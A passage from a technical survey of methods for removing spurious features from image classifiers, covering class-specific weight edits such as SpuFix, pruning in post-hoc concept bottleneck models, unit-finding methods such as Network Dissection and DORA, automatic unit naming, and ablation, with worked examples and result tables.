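In VGG16 and ResNet50, the reactive version kept all of P-ClArC's gain on artifact images and avoided nearly all of its loss on clean ones. However, these tables don't include F1 scores, so it's hard to rule out that the networks give the same answer for every image. On ISIC2019, an accuracy of 59% or 60% is not much more than a network would get by always answering "nevus".

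The condition can't improve a projection that doesn't work. In the ViT, the detectors separated images with and without these artifacts very well (areas under the curve of 0.97 to 1.0), but projection barely changed the predictions. The condition also doesn't help when projection is already harmless. In a network that reads electrocardiograms, constant noise in one lead caused false diagnoses of an enlarged heart chamber in 43% of the recordings from people without one. Projection reduced this to 2% with or without the condition, and clean accuracy stayed at 96%.

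Inserted artifacts are also easier to detect than some real ones. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the detector's area under the curve was 0.70 at VGG16's fourth convolutional layer and 0.98 at its tenth. The best layer for detecting an artifact may not be the best one for removing it, so it makes sense to choose the two layers separately.

Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their independent comparison because it was too recent, so they provide no outside check of these results.

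### Conditional edits in language models and image generators

Activation steering in language models has a similar problem. It adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse harmful requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) explains that steering towards refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Its method, CAST, uses a second vector to represent the condition. If the activations align closely enough with this vector, CAST applies the steering vector from then on. The check happens only once, during the first pass, so it adds very little computation to a long answer. According to the paper, the results depend heavily on the choice of settings. R-ClArC has the same problem because its detectors also need a well-chosen threshold.

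The condition can also determine the direction of the edit. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) deals with models that judge an argument by how plausible it sounds instead of by its logic. The method estimates from the activations whether an argument is valid, then steers in opposite directions for valid and invalid arguments. In a small Llama model, a variant called K-CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 points.

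This result is useful, but the check estimates the same answer the model is supposed to give. Some of the gain may therefore come from the check, much as the detector seems to have produced most of the improvement in the backdoored ResNet18. Comparing the steered model with the check alone would show how much steering adds.

Other methods replace the single decision for the whole input with a separate one for each unit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) estimates how likely a unit's current value x is under each of several concepts. If f(x | c) is the density of such values for concept c, and all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that x came from the unwanted concept u is

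π(x) = f(x | u) / Σ f(x | c)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. For example, with two concepts and densities of 0.3 for the unwanted one and 0.1 for the other, the probability is 0.75. The method reduces the unit's activation almost to zero if its value is very typical of the unwanted concept. It makes no change if the value lies outside the central part of that concept's range, where the estimated densities are unreliable.

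*GAPS* (2026) applies a related rule to steering, changing a unit only while its value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the desired one. These rules could leave more of an artifact sample intact than R-ClArC does, because they don't have to alter every unit that the artifact direction involves. However, they need a good estimate of each unit's distribution, and they treat units separately even if the concept depends on a combination of them.

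A condition can also apply to part of an image. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) removes concepts from models that generate images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. The method edits only the positions in the image where any feature associated with the concept exceeds its average activation.

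The same idea could suit a classifier that relies on a local artifact such as a band-aid. A projection at an early enough convolutional layer could act only where the band-aid appears, leaving the activations over the lesion unchanged. This approach would help much less with a colour cast, which covers the lesion too.

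## Removing a feature from one class's score

A bird feeder is poor evidence for a hummingbird but good evidence for a class of garden equipment. Projecting out the feeder feature at an inner layer affects both classes' scores. R-ClArC's class condition doesn't prevent this, because it only selects which inputs to correct. But the final layer has separate weights for each class, so editing them can remove the feature from one class's score without changing the others.

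### A score as a sum of contributions

Let φ(x) be the activations that enter the final layer. The score of class k is

f_k(x) = w_kᵀφ(x) + b_k

Each unit contributes its activation times the weight that class k gives it. To remove an artifact direction v from this score only, one can apply the folded form of P-ClArC to a single row of the weight matrix, which gives

f′_k(x) = f_k(x) − (w_kᵀv) vᵀ(φ(x) − z)

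For example, if a feeder raises the component along v by 3 and w_kᵀv is 2 for "hummingbird", the feeder adds 6 to the hummingbird score, and the edit removes that 6.

A prediction depends on the differences between class scores. Suppose a band-aid adds 2 to the "benign" score and subtracts 2 from the "malignant" score. Deleting its contribution to "benign" reduces its effect on the difference from 4 to 2, and removing the other 2 requires editing "malignant" as well. Class-specific removal therefore makes most sense when there are many classes and a feature mainly supports one of them.

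### SpuFix

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, applied this idea to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their method, SpuFix, first multiplies each activation by the class's weight for that unit:

ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x)

The entries of ψ_k add up to the class score, apart from the constant b_k. A principal component analysis of ψ_k over the training images of class k then finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much the images vary along them. With ψ̄_k for the mean over those images and **1** for a vector of ones, component l contributes

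α_l(x) = (**1**ᵀv_l) · v_lᵀ(ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k)

The score is the sum of all these contributions plus a constant. If S_k is the set of components that people have judged spurious, the corrected score is

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over l in S_k

Suppose a class has two units, with components v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and an image's weighted activations exceed the class mean by (4, 2). The projection of this difference is 4 on v₁ and 2 on v₂. The entries of v₁ add up to 1.4 and those of v₂ to 0.2, so the components contribute 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the total excess of 6. If v₁ represents the feeder, SpuFix lowers the score by 5.6.

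SpuFix applies the P-ClArC projection to the weighted activations of one class, with two differences. Its anchor is the mean over all training images of the class, including those that show the feature, so it removes only the excess over that average. It also leaves negative contributions unchanged, because Neuhaus and colleagues think they have a different meaning.

Judging the components took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. In such a network, adjusting a plain grey image to maximise α_l produces a recognisable picture of the feature, whereas in an ordinary network it produces noise. For each class, a person looked at ten components, each with its generated picture, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps. A component counted as spurious if all three pointed to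 something other than the class object. After a second person checked the choices, 322 components in 233 classes remained. These included the feeder component for "hummingbird", a class in which 15% of the training images showed a fully visible feeder.

### Transferring the fix to another classifier

Other ImageNet classifiers need no new labels. For each spurious component, SpuFix computes α_l with the robust network on the training images of the class, then finds the direction b_l in the other network's weighted activations ψ̃_k that varies most closely with it:

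b_l ∝ Σ (ψ̃_k(x) − mean of ψ̃_k) · α_l(x), summed over the training images of class k

This is a pattern CAV estimated within one class, with a continuous amount as its label instead of 0 or 1. The directions for several components may not be perpendicular, so SpuFix corrects for their overlap with the same matrix inverse that P-ClArC uses for several artifacts. It then subtracts the positive contributions as before.

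### Images that show only the feature

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. The photographs show the feature without the class object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car. For each class, they used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the predicted probability of the class separates these photographs from ImageNet validation images of the class. An area of 1 means that every validation image of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than every photograph of a feeder without one.

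| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 → 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 88.2% → 88.2% | 0.912 → 0.914 |

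SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 in the robust ResNet50, the network in which people judged the components. Its gains in other networks were mostly small, including 8% of the gap in ConvNeXt-L and 2% in the CLIP model. A transferred direction only approximates the original component, and another network may have learned the feature in a different form. For ViT-B, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k helped far more than SpuFix, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the features, including flags and bird feeders.

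Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points for nearly all the classifiers, and by up to 0.7 for versions of ResNet50. Neuhaus and colleagues think part of the loss in the robust network is harmless. In classes such as "puck", the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so the network could only have been right by relying on the surroundings.

The test favours SpuFix somewhat, because Neuhaus and colleagues ranked millions of images by α_l, the quantity SpuFix removes, to find the photographs. They therefore collected another 30 photographs without using any model. The robust network mistook 21 of them for the associated class before the edit and 7 after it. For American flags without a flagpole, the errors fell from 7 out of 10 to 0. This is good evidence that the edit works in the robust network, but the check did not cover the transferred versions.

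A classifier can also have a high area under the curve and still make many wrong predictions, because the metric depends only on how the images are ranked. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills.

### Setting a concept's weight to zero

The components in SpuFix have no names until a person looks at them. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a list of named concepts and computes the class scores from those alone, so the terms have names from the start. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an existing network into one. The conversion keeps the trained layers and replaces the final one:

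1. Collect a direction cᵢ for each concept, either as an SVM filter from example images or as a CLIP text embedding.
2. Compute each concept's score, sᵢ = cᵢᵀφ(x)/‖cᵢ‖².
3. Train a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept scores.

The conversion itself requires training and can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. A hybrid version reached 68.0% by adding a second linear layer that takes the original activations as input.

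Once the new layer exists, an edit needs no data. If the "table" score relies on dogs, one sets the weight of "dog" to zero for "table" and keeps it for every other class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this pruning. Because it also lowers the total weight behind the class, they tested a version that enlarges the remaining positive weights to compensate:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ(1 + ‖w_P‖₁/‖w_R‖₁)

Here w_P contains the pruned weights and w_R the remaining ones, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For example, with weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood", pruning "dog" doubles the other two to 4 and 2, which restores the total of 6.

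They tested both versions in ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context. In one scenario, every training image of a table also contained a dog, but no test image of a table did. The last column shows, for reference, the results of fine-tuning the model on images from the test distribution.

| Model | No edit | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
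| Bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of the gain from fine-tuning, and pruning alone about a seventh. The hybrid gained less, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected, because its second layer can still use information about the dog.

This test concerns a different error from the one SpuFix corrects. Deleting a positive weight raises the "table" score for a picture of a table without a dog only if the picture's dog score is negative, so the edit removes a penalty for the missing dog, which SpuFix leaves in place. Rescaling, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain, may also raise the "table" score for pictures of other things.

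In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers chose which of a class's ten strongest concepts to prune, without knowing what the shortcut was. They took about 34 seconds per scenario and raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. These figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edited model wrongly assigned more pictures of other things to that class.

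### Replication and later tests

A 2024 replication did not confirm the benefit of pruning. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same 86.4% accuracy on MetaShift with no edit, with pruning, and with pruning and rescaling. When people chose the concepts, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3%. A search that repeatedly picked the most helpful deletion still ended at 74.7%, so poor choices don't explain the drop.

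The replication is also inconclusive because its unedited models were already as accurate as the fine-tuned ones in the original experiment. Those models may have barely relied on the spurious concepts, leaving pruning nothing to correct, or the two experiments may have measured accuracy on different images.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ran a further test in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* with a larger image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. They had six people mark the concepts that seemed spurious, then removed these for all classes at once. For comparison, they used PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are typical image patches that it learns during training. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

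| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | 63.5 / 25.8 | 61.2 / 13.9 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift | 92.9 / 84.5 | 89.0 / 73.9 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 92.3 / 71.9 | 92.6 / 74.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 80.9 / 52.4 | 81.4 / 55.0 |

Removal helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the bottleneck, with only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the shortcut and made little use of the valid ones. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts, so more remained to support the prediction. The bottleneck's results also varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

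When a language model chose the concepts instead, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. Random guessing would average 50% on a two-class task, so lost information can't fully explain the drop. The deletion probably also shifted the balance between the two scores, much as a projection does without a suitable anchor. Enouen and Galhotra don't describe rescaling the remaining weights or adjusting the constants in this test, either of which might have prevented some of the loss in accuracy.

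### Features that aren't separate terms

Deleting a term removes a feature only if no other term carries it. After pruning "dog", the score for "table" still responds to dogs if the direction of any remaining concept, such as "fur", overlaps with the dog's effect on the activations. Enouen and Galhotra saw evidence of such substitutes when they removed concepts and then retrained the final layer on the same biased images. Backgrounds such as "beach", "lake" and "forest" supported the original predictions on Waterbirds, but the retrained layer relied on "water" and "bamboo" instead.

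A concept's name may also be misleading. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that even random directions can serve as "concepts" with competitive accuracy. If the activations vary in only m dimensions, m random directions are generally enough to reconstruct them exactly, and the final layer can use the reconstruction without relying on any concept. So high accuracy doesn't show that the weight named "dog" measures dogs. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two common causes of misleading names. The example images may look different from those in the task, or an image-text model may consistently mislabel them, for instance by always assigning "sky" and "clouds" together. Pruning "sky" would then remove clouds as well.

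Refitting the final layer can change many more terms than a person would delete by hand. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), deep feature reweighting, which refits this layer, left 65% of the weights at zero on Waterbirds and 96% on a skin-lesion dataset. Unlike pruning, this method requires images from every group.

Changing the final layer can't help if earlier layers have already combined the artifact with valid evidence. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer computes max(0, r − 2q), where r measures how irregular a lesion's border is and q is 1 if there is a band-aid and 0 otherwise. For a lesion with r = 1.5, the unit outputs 1.5 without a band-aid and 0 with one. If no other unit measures the border, the final layer gets no information about it when a band-aid is present, and deleting or reweighting terms can't recover it.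 Removing the band-aid signal before it reaches that unit would restore the output to 1.5.

Sometimes the network never learned the valid feature. The puck in ImageNet's "puck" images is often tiny or out of view, and a ConvNeXt-L predicted "puck" for every test photograph of ice hockey that had no puck in it. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends entirely on the players and the rink. Removing the contributions of those features from the class score would stop the false positives, but it would leave the class with no evidence for recognising a puck.

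## Finding the units that respond to an artifact

Unit pruning finds the units that respond to the artifact and switches them off, instead of estimating a direction. This works only if a few units encode the artifact and have little other function.

That premise can fail in two ways. First, the artifact may affect many units a little. If the artifact's direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, ablating the second unit removes 64% of the direction's squared length and leaves 36% in the first unit. If a hundred units share the artifact equally, each ablation removes only 1%.

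Second, a unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and ablating it removes its response to all of them. *DUNE* (2026) describes a language-model unit that was automatically labeled "mathematical limits and infinity" but also responds to passages about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and the US no-fly list.

However, single units do seem to match recognizable concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many different concepts matched single units in the last convolutional layer of the image network AlexNet. When they rotated the layer's activations at random, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. Many units may still be polysemantic. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend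 and colleagues (2026) note that in tests of an earlier method, FALCON, only about 20% of units met its criteria for a concise description.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection treats each channel of a convolutional layer as an attempt to outline a concept:

1. Run the network on a set of labelled images and find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
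2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call this region M.
3. Compare M with the region L that people have labelled as the concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with both sums running over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Suppose the band-aids in a set of images cover 20,000 pixels, a unit's marked regions cover 15,000, and the two overlap in 7,000. The union is 28,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

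*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size reach it when only 8% of each overlaps the other. The threshold is still well above chance, since two regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025 if they overlapped at random.

The fixed 0.5% also keeps the IoU low for large artifacts. A colour cast on half of the images covers 50% of all pixels, so the IoU can't exceed about 0.5/50 = 0.01, even for a unit that responds only to the cast. The method therefore suits band-aids and watermarks much better than stain colours, unless one marks a larger share of the positions.

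The method also finds only concepts that someone has labelled. Bau and colleagues used Broden, which labels more than 1,000 everyday objects, parts, materials and colours. An artifact would normally need new masks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) did something similar for chest X-rays, using the boxes that medical datasets provide around eight kinds of abnormality.

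### Comparing units without data

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, look for suspicious units using only the model. They assume that a unit for watermarks will behave unlike most of its layer, because watermarks have little in common with the objects the network is meant to recognise. The method has four steps:

1. For each unit, start from noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the unit's activation. Several runs give several "preferred" images.
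2. Feed unit i's preferred images to the network and record the average activation of every unit in the layer as a vector rᵢ.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of units from the angle between their vectors:

   d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

4. Flag units that are unusually isolated compared with their nearest neighbours, and have a person look at their preferred images.

Suppose a layer has two units, and each has an activation of 4 on its own preferred images and 3 on the other's. Their vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.14. If neither unit responds to the other's images, the distance is 0.71.

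Synthetic images can reveal that a unit responds to a concept missing from the available data. For example, synthetic images for one unit in a CLIP network show that it responds to *Star Wars*. The ImageNet photographs that activate this unit most are misleading, because ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures.

Bykov and colleagues applied the method to the last feature layers of three networks trained on ImageNet and flagged about 1% of the units in each.

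| Network | Units in layer | Flagged | Flagged units that resembled detectors of Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 154 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 397, 484, 806, 1131 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 768 |

To check these units, they took 998 ImageNet images and made a copy of each with seven random Chinese characters in a random place, then did the same with Latin letters. Unit 154 in ResNet18 separated the images with Chinese characters from the originals with an area under the curve of 0.94, the highest of any unit in the layer. DenseNet121 also had a unit for Latin text, unit 427, which they found only after raising the flagged share to 3.5%.

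Units close to the flagged ones responded to the inserted text too. In ResNet18, unit 154 belonged to a group of seven such units, and the other six were not flagged. Pruning only the flagged units would have left those six watermark detectors in place. Searching for outliers has this inherent weakness because a unit with many similar neighbours isn't isolated. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if an artifact affects a large share of the layer.

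An outlier unit also doesn't necessarily respond to an artifact. In the CLIP network, only one of six flagged units, a detector of white backgrounds, seemed undesirable. The others appeared to represent rare but natural concepts. Even a text detector can be useful, since ImageNet's classes include menus and book jackets.

The text detectors still responded to text after fine-tuning. After Bykov and colleagues retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays, unit 427's area under the curve for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. Hospitals often print text on X-rays, so a shortcut learned from one dataset could plausibly carry over to another task.

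### Naming units automatically

Other methods name every unit, so that one can search the names for words such as "watermark" or "ruler". Early versions chose the name from a fixed list or trained a captioning model on human descriptions of units. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which needs neither. DnD collects the images and image crops that activate a unit most, captions them, and has GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into five candidate names. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate. DnD chooses the name mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit, and partly by how closely they resemble the original images.

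The generated pictures help to name units that respond to artifacts. If a watermark unit's top images are all cartons with watermarks, the captions will probably mention cartons. Generated cartons without watermarks should barely activate the unit, which would count against "carton" as its name. However, the method can choose the correct name only if "watermark" is among the five candidates.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a loop. A language model is given the names tried so far with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the name's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general name, the loop keeps the name with the highest score. One unit's early names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". For a quarter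 of the units on average, the final name came from the language model rather than the initial list of ImageNet classes.

This loop could still miss an artifact if the generator can't produce it or the initial names are unrelated to it. For example, the loop failed to find "graduation attire" as a feature of one unit because it started from unrelated ImageNet labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that specialised fields such as medical imaging may lack good enough generators.

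### How reliable the names are

A name can fit the images that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct name is "pet". A test that shows people only the images that activate the unit can't rule out "animal", which is too broad, because it fits all of them. A test that uses only images of the named concept can't rule out "dog", which is too narrow, because every image of a dog activates the unit. The IoU scores are 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

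They tested 18 measures of how well a name fits a unit by making the labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including IoU and the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. The area under the curve failed, which makes sense for a rare concept. If half of its images lose their label at random, the other half still activate the unit strongly and the few mislabelled images barely affect the comparison group, so the score hardly falls. Unit 154's score of 0.94 therefore shows that it responds to Chinese characters, but not that it responds only to them. A unit for any dense pattern of dark strokes might score just as well.

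Results for automatic names depend heavily on the measure. Across six trained networks, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average area under the curve of 0.95 for LINE, 0.84 for an older method called CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for DnD, though a software bug lowered DnD's scores on two of the networks. On real images, they measured the correlation between a unit's activation and an image-text model's estimate of how well the unit's name fits each image. The average was about 0.05 for LINE, 0.04 for DnD and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. Even a correct name would score well below 1, because most images don't contain the concept and the estimates are noisy. But correlations this low give little reason to think that a name describes everything a unit does.

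In another test, Bouanani and colleagues compared a unit's average activation on generated pictures of the thing it was named after with its highest activation on any real image. In two ResNets, the average was only 28% to 42% of the maximum, depending on the naming method. Even a correct name would score below 100%, but some names were clearly wrong. For example, a unit that detects cartons can be named "cat" because cats often sit in cartons.

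Their remedy pairs each top image with a similar one that activates the unit less than average, and removes what they have in common. If p and q are the two images' CLIP embeddings, scaled to length one, the corrected embedding is

p − γ(pᵀq)q

With γ = 1, this is a projection with an anchor of zero. The correction improved the activation scores but sometimes removed too much. For example, the name of an elephant unit changed to "elephant tree" because the paired images showed other animals. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the right name.

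A wrong name could also lead someone to prune valid evidence. Bouanani and colleagues examined features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a skin-lesion model's activations. Several naming methods labeled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken and sounds like an artifact. Using the contrastive method, they found that the feature responded to dark streaks along a nail, which can be a sign of melanoma.

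Polysemantic units are harder still, because most methods give each unit a single name. *NeuronScope* (2026) grouped the text segments that activate one unit in Llama 3.1 8B and found several distinct meanings. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that their loop may explore only one of a unit's meanings, although the list of names it tried can reveal others. So before pruning a unit, it makes sense to look at a sample of everything that activates it, including images that activate it only moderately.

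### Detecting an artifact and changing the decision

Network Dissection, DORA and automatic naming all look for units whose activation changes when the artifact is present. Pruning needs units whose output also changes the decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that Network Dissection doesn't test whether removing a unit would affect the network.

Suppose three units feed directly into the "carton" score, and someone adds a watermark to an image.

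| Unit | Change in activation | Weight for "carton" | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A search for units that respond to the watermark would rank A first, but A doesn't affect the score. C affects the score but doesn't respond to the watermark, and may represent a valid feature such as cardboard edges. The shortcut depends on B, the only unit of the three that both responds to the watermark and affects the score.

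Attribution methods estimate influence. In the final layer, they can use each unit's contribution to the class score, as in the last column. For an earlier layer, one can estimate how much the class score f would fall if unit i were reset from its activation aᵢ to a value zᵢ:

(aᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂aᵢ

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation can also rank units by the relevance it assigns them. Ranking units by their contribution on ordinary cartons would put C near the top, so it is better to compare the same images with and without the artifact.

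Bykov and colleagues collected some evidence that ResNet18's watermark units influence its predictions. They fed the units' preferred images back into the network, which mostly predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". This fits earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers associate Chinese watermarks with cartons. But those images activate many units at once, so the test can't show how much any one unit contributed. A more direct test would be easy in this layer, because the units feed straight into the class scores and their weights give their influence exactly.

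Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs, which they call a causal analysis. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the unit detects the object, but it doesn't show how the unit affects the prediction.

Measuring a unit's influence directly requires ablating it and observing the class score. Testing units one at a time can miss a shortcut that several units share. For example, if the score depends on the larger of two activations and a watermark raises both to 3, ablating either unit alone leaves the score unchanged, while ablating both removes the watermark's effect. The group of seven watermark units in ResNet18 makes such redundancy plausible, so one should also test similar units together.

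## Switching units off in image models

Ablation sets a unit to a fixed value, either zero (zero ablation) or the unit's average over a set of reference images (mean ablation). In a convolutional layer, the fixed value replaces every value in a channel's grid. Most researchers call this pruning, and many also retrain part of the network afterwards, which greatly affects how to interpret their results.

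### Ablation as a projection along an axis

Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Ablating unit i gives

a′ = a − eᵢeᵢᵀ(a − z)

Switching off unit i applies the P-ClArC formula with v = eᵢ, the unit's axis. The anchor z is zero for zero ablation and the vector of mean activations for mean ablation. Ablating several units requires no matrix inverse, because their axes are perpendicular.

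As with any projection, an anchor of zero can shift the scores of clean images. Both kinds of ablation discard the unit's variation across clean images. If the unit outputs zero on all clean images, as an ideal artifact detector would, the two kinds are identical. Refitting a linear layer on the ablated activations also removes the difference, because the layer's constant term can absorb any fixed value.

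If the artifact changes only unit i, ablation removes it exactly. Otherwise some of it remains. Let d be the change in activations that the artifact causes, and let w contain the weights of a class in a linear final layer. The artifact adds wᵀd to the class score. After ablating the units in a set S, it still adds

Σ wᵢdᵢ, summed over the units not in S

This remainder can be larger than the original effect. With d = (3, 4) and w = (2, −1), the artifact adds 6 − 4 = 2 to the score. Switching off the second unit, which responds more strongly to the artifact, leaves an effect of 6, because that unit was cancelling most of the first unit's contribution. Projecting out the artifact's direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves no effect.

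### Do shortcuts line up with units?

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested unit pruning on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. They used three pretrained networks, ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2, the last of which is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. For every unit in the final activations, they used an attribution method to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced it. A unit's score was its average attribution on the bird minus its average attribution on the background. They kept the N units with the highest scores and trained a new linear classifier on them, using the biased training images and leaving the rest of the network fixed.

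Discarding units might help only because a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less. A control experiment tested whether the units themselves mattered. It multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix, scored the new coordinates in the same way, and again kept the best N.

Rotating the activations, as in the rotation test of *Network Dissection*, keeps all the information but mixes the units. Suppose one unit measures the background, b, and another measures the bird, c. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are (b + c)/√2 and (c − b)/√2. Dropping either coordinate still leaves b in the other. So if selecting which units to drop works on the original units but not on the rotated coordinates, the shortcut must align at least partly with the original units.

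The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from classifiers trained on images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, and shows roughly what a linear classifier could achieve.

| Network | All units | Selected units | Selected after rotation | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 67.7 (N = 100) | 55.8 (N = 300) | 82.9 |
| RegNetY | 83.5 | 88.0 (N = 350) | 85.6 (N = 350) | 94.1 |
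| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 79.8 (N = 100) | 76.6 (N = 100) | 94.6 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 88.6 (N = 700) | 89.2 (N = 700) | 94.6 |

In ResNet-50, keeping 100 units closed a third of the gap to balanced training. The two selections in that row differ in size, but Darbinyan and colleagues also compared selections of equal size N and found that the rotated coordinates did significantly worse for N up to 250. The evidence for RegNetY is weaker, because the rotated coordinates did significantly worse only for N up to about 150 and still beat the full set of units at 350, so some of RegNetY's gain may have come from having fewer inputs.

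Selecting units didn't help in DINOv2, which has fewer than 800 of them. Keeping only 100 did considerable harm, and keeping 700 made almost no difference. The scores also varied less between units than in ResNet-50, which suggests that most units respond to both the bird and the background.

The bird and background information was still separable in other directions. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear map that divides the activations into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% in DINOv2, close to the 94.6% from balanced training. The map and pruning used different information, since training the map requires background labels and examples from every group, while scoring the units requires masks of the birds. But the result suggests that pruning failed in DINOv2 because the background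 wasn't aligned with individual units. This limitation could matter in practice because models trained without labels can also learn shortcuts, as Kauffmann and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (2025).

### Separate groups of units

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) argue that networks learn shortcuts and valid features in two separate groups of units. Their clearest evidence comes from small networks with 100 hidden units, trained on lists of −1s and 1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten numbers in the list, and the shortcut, the product of four others, matched the label in 90% of the examples. Some units learned the shortcut early and almost all of these kept it, while others gradually learned the valid feature.

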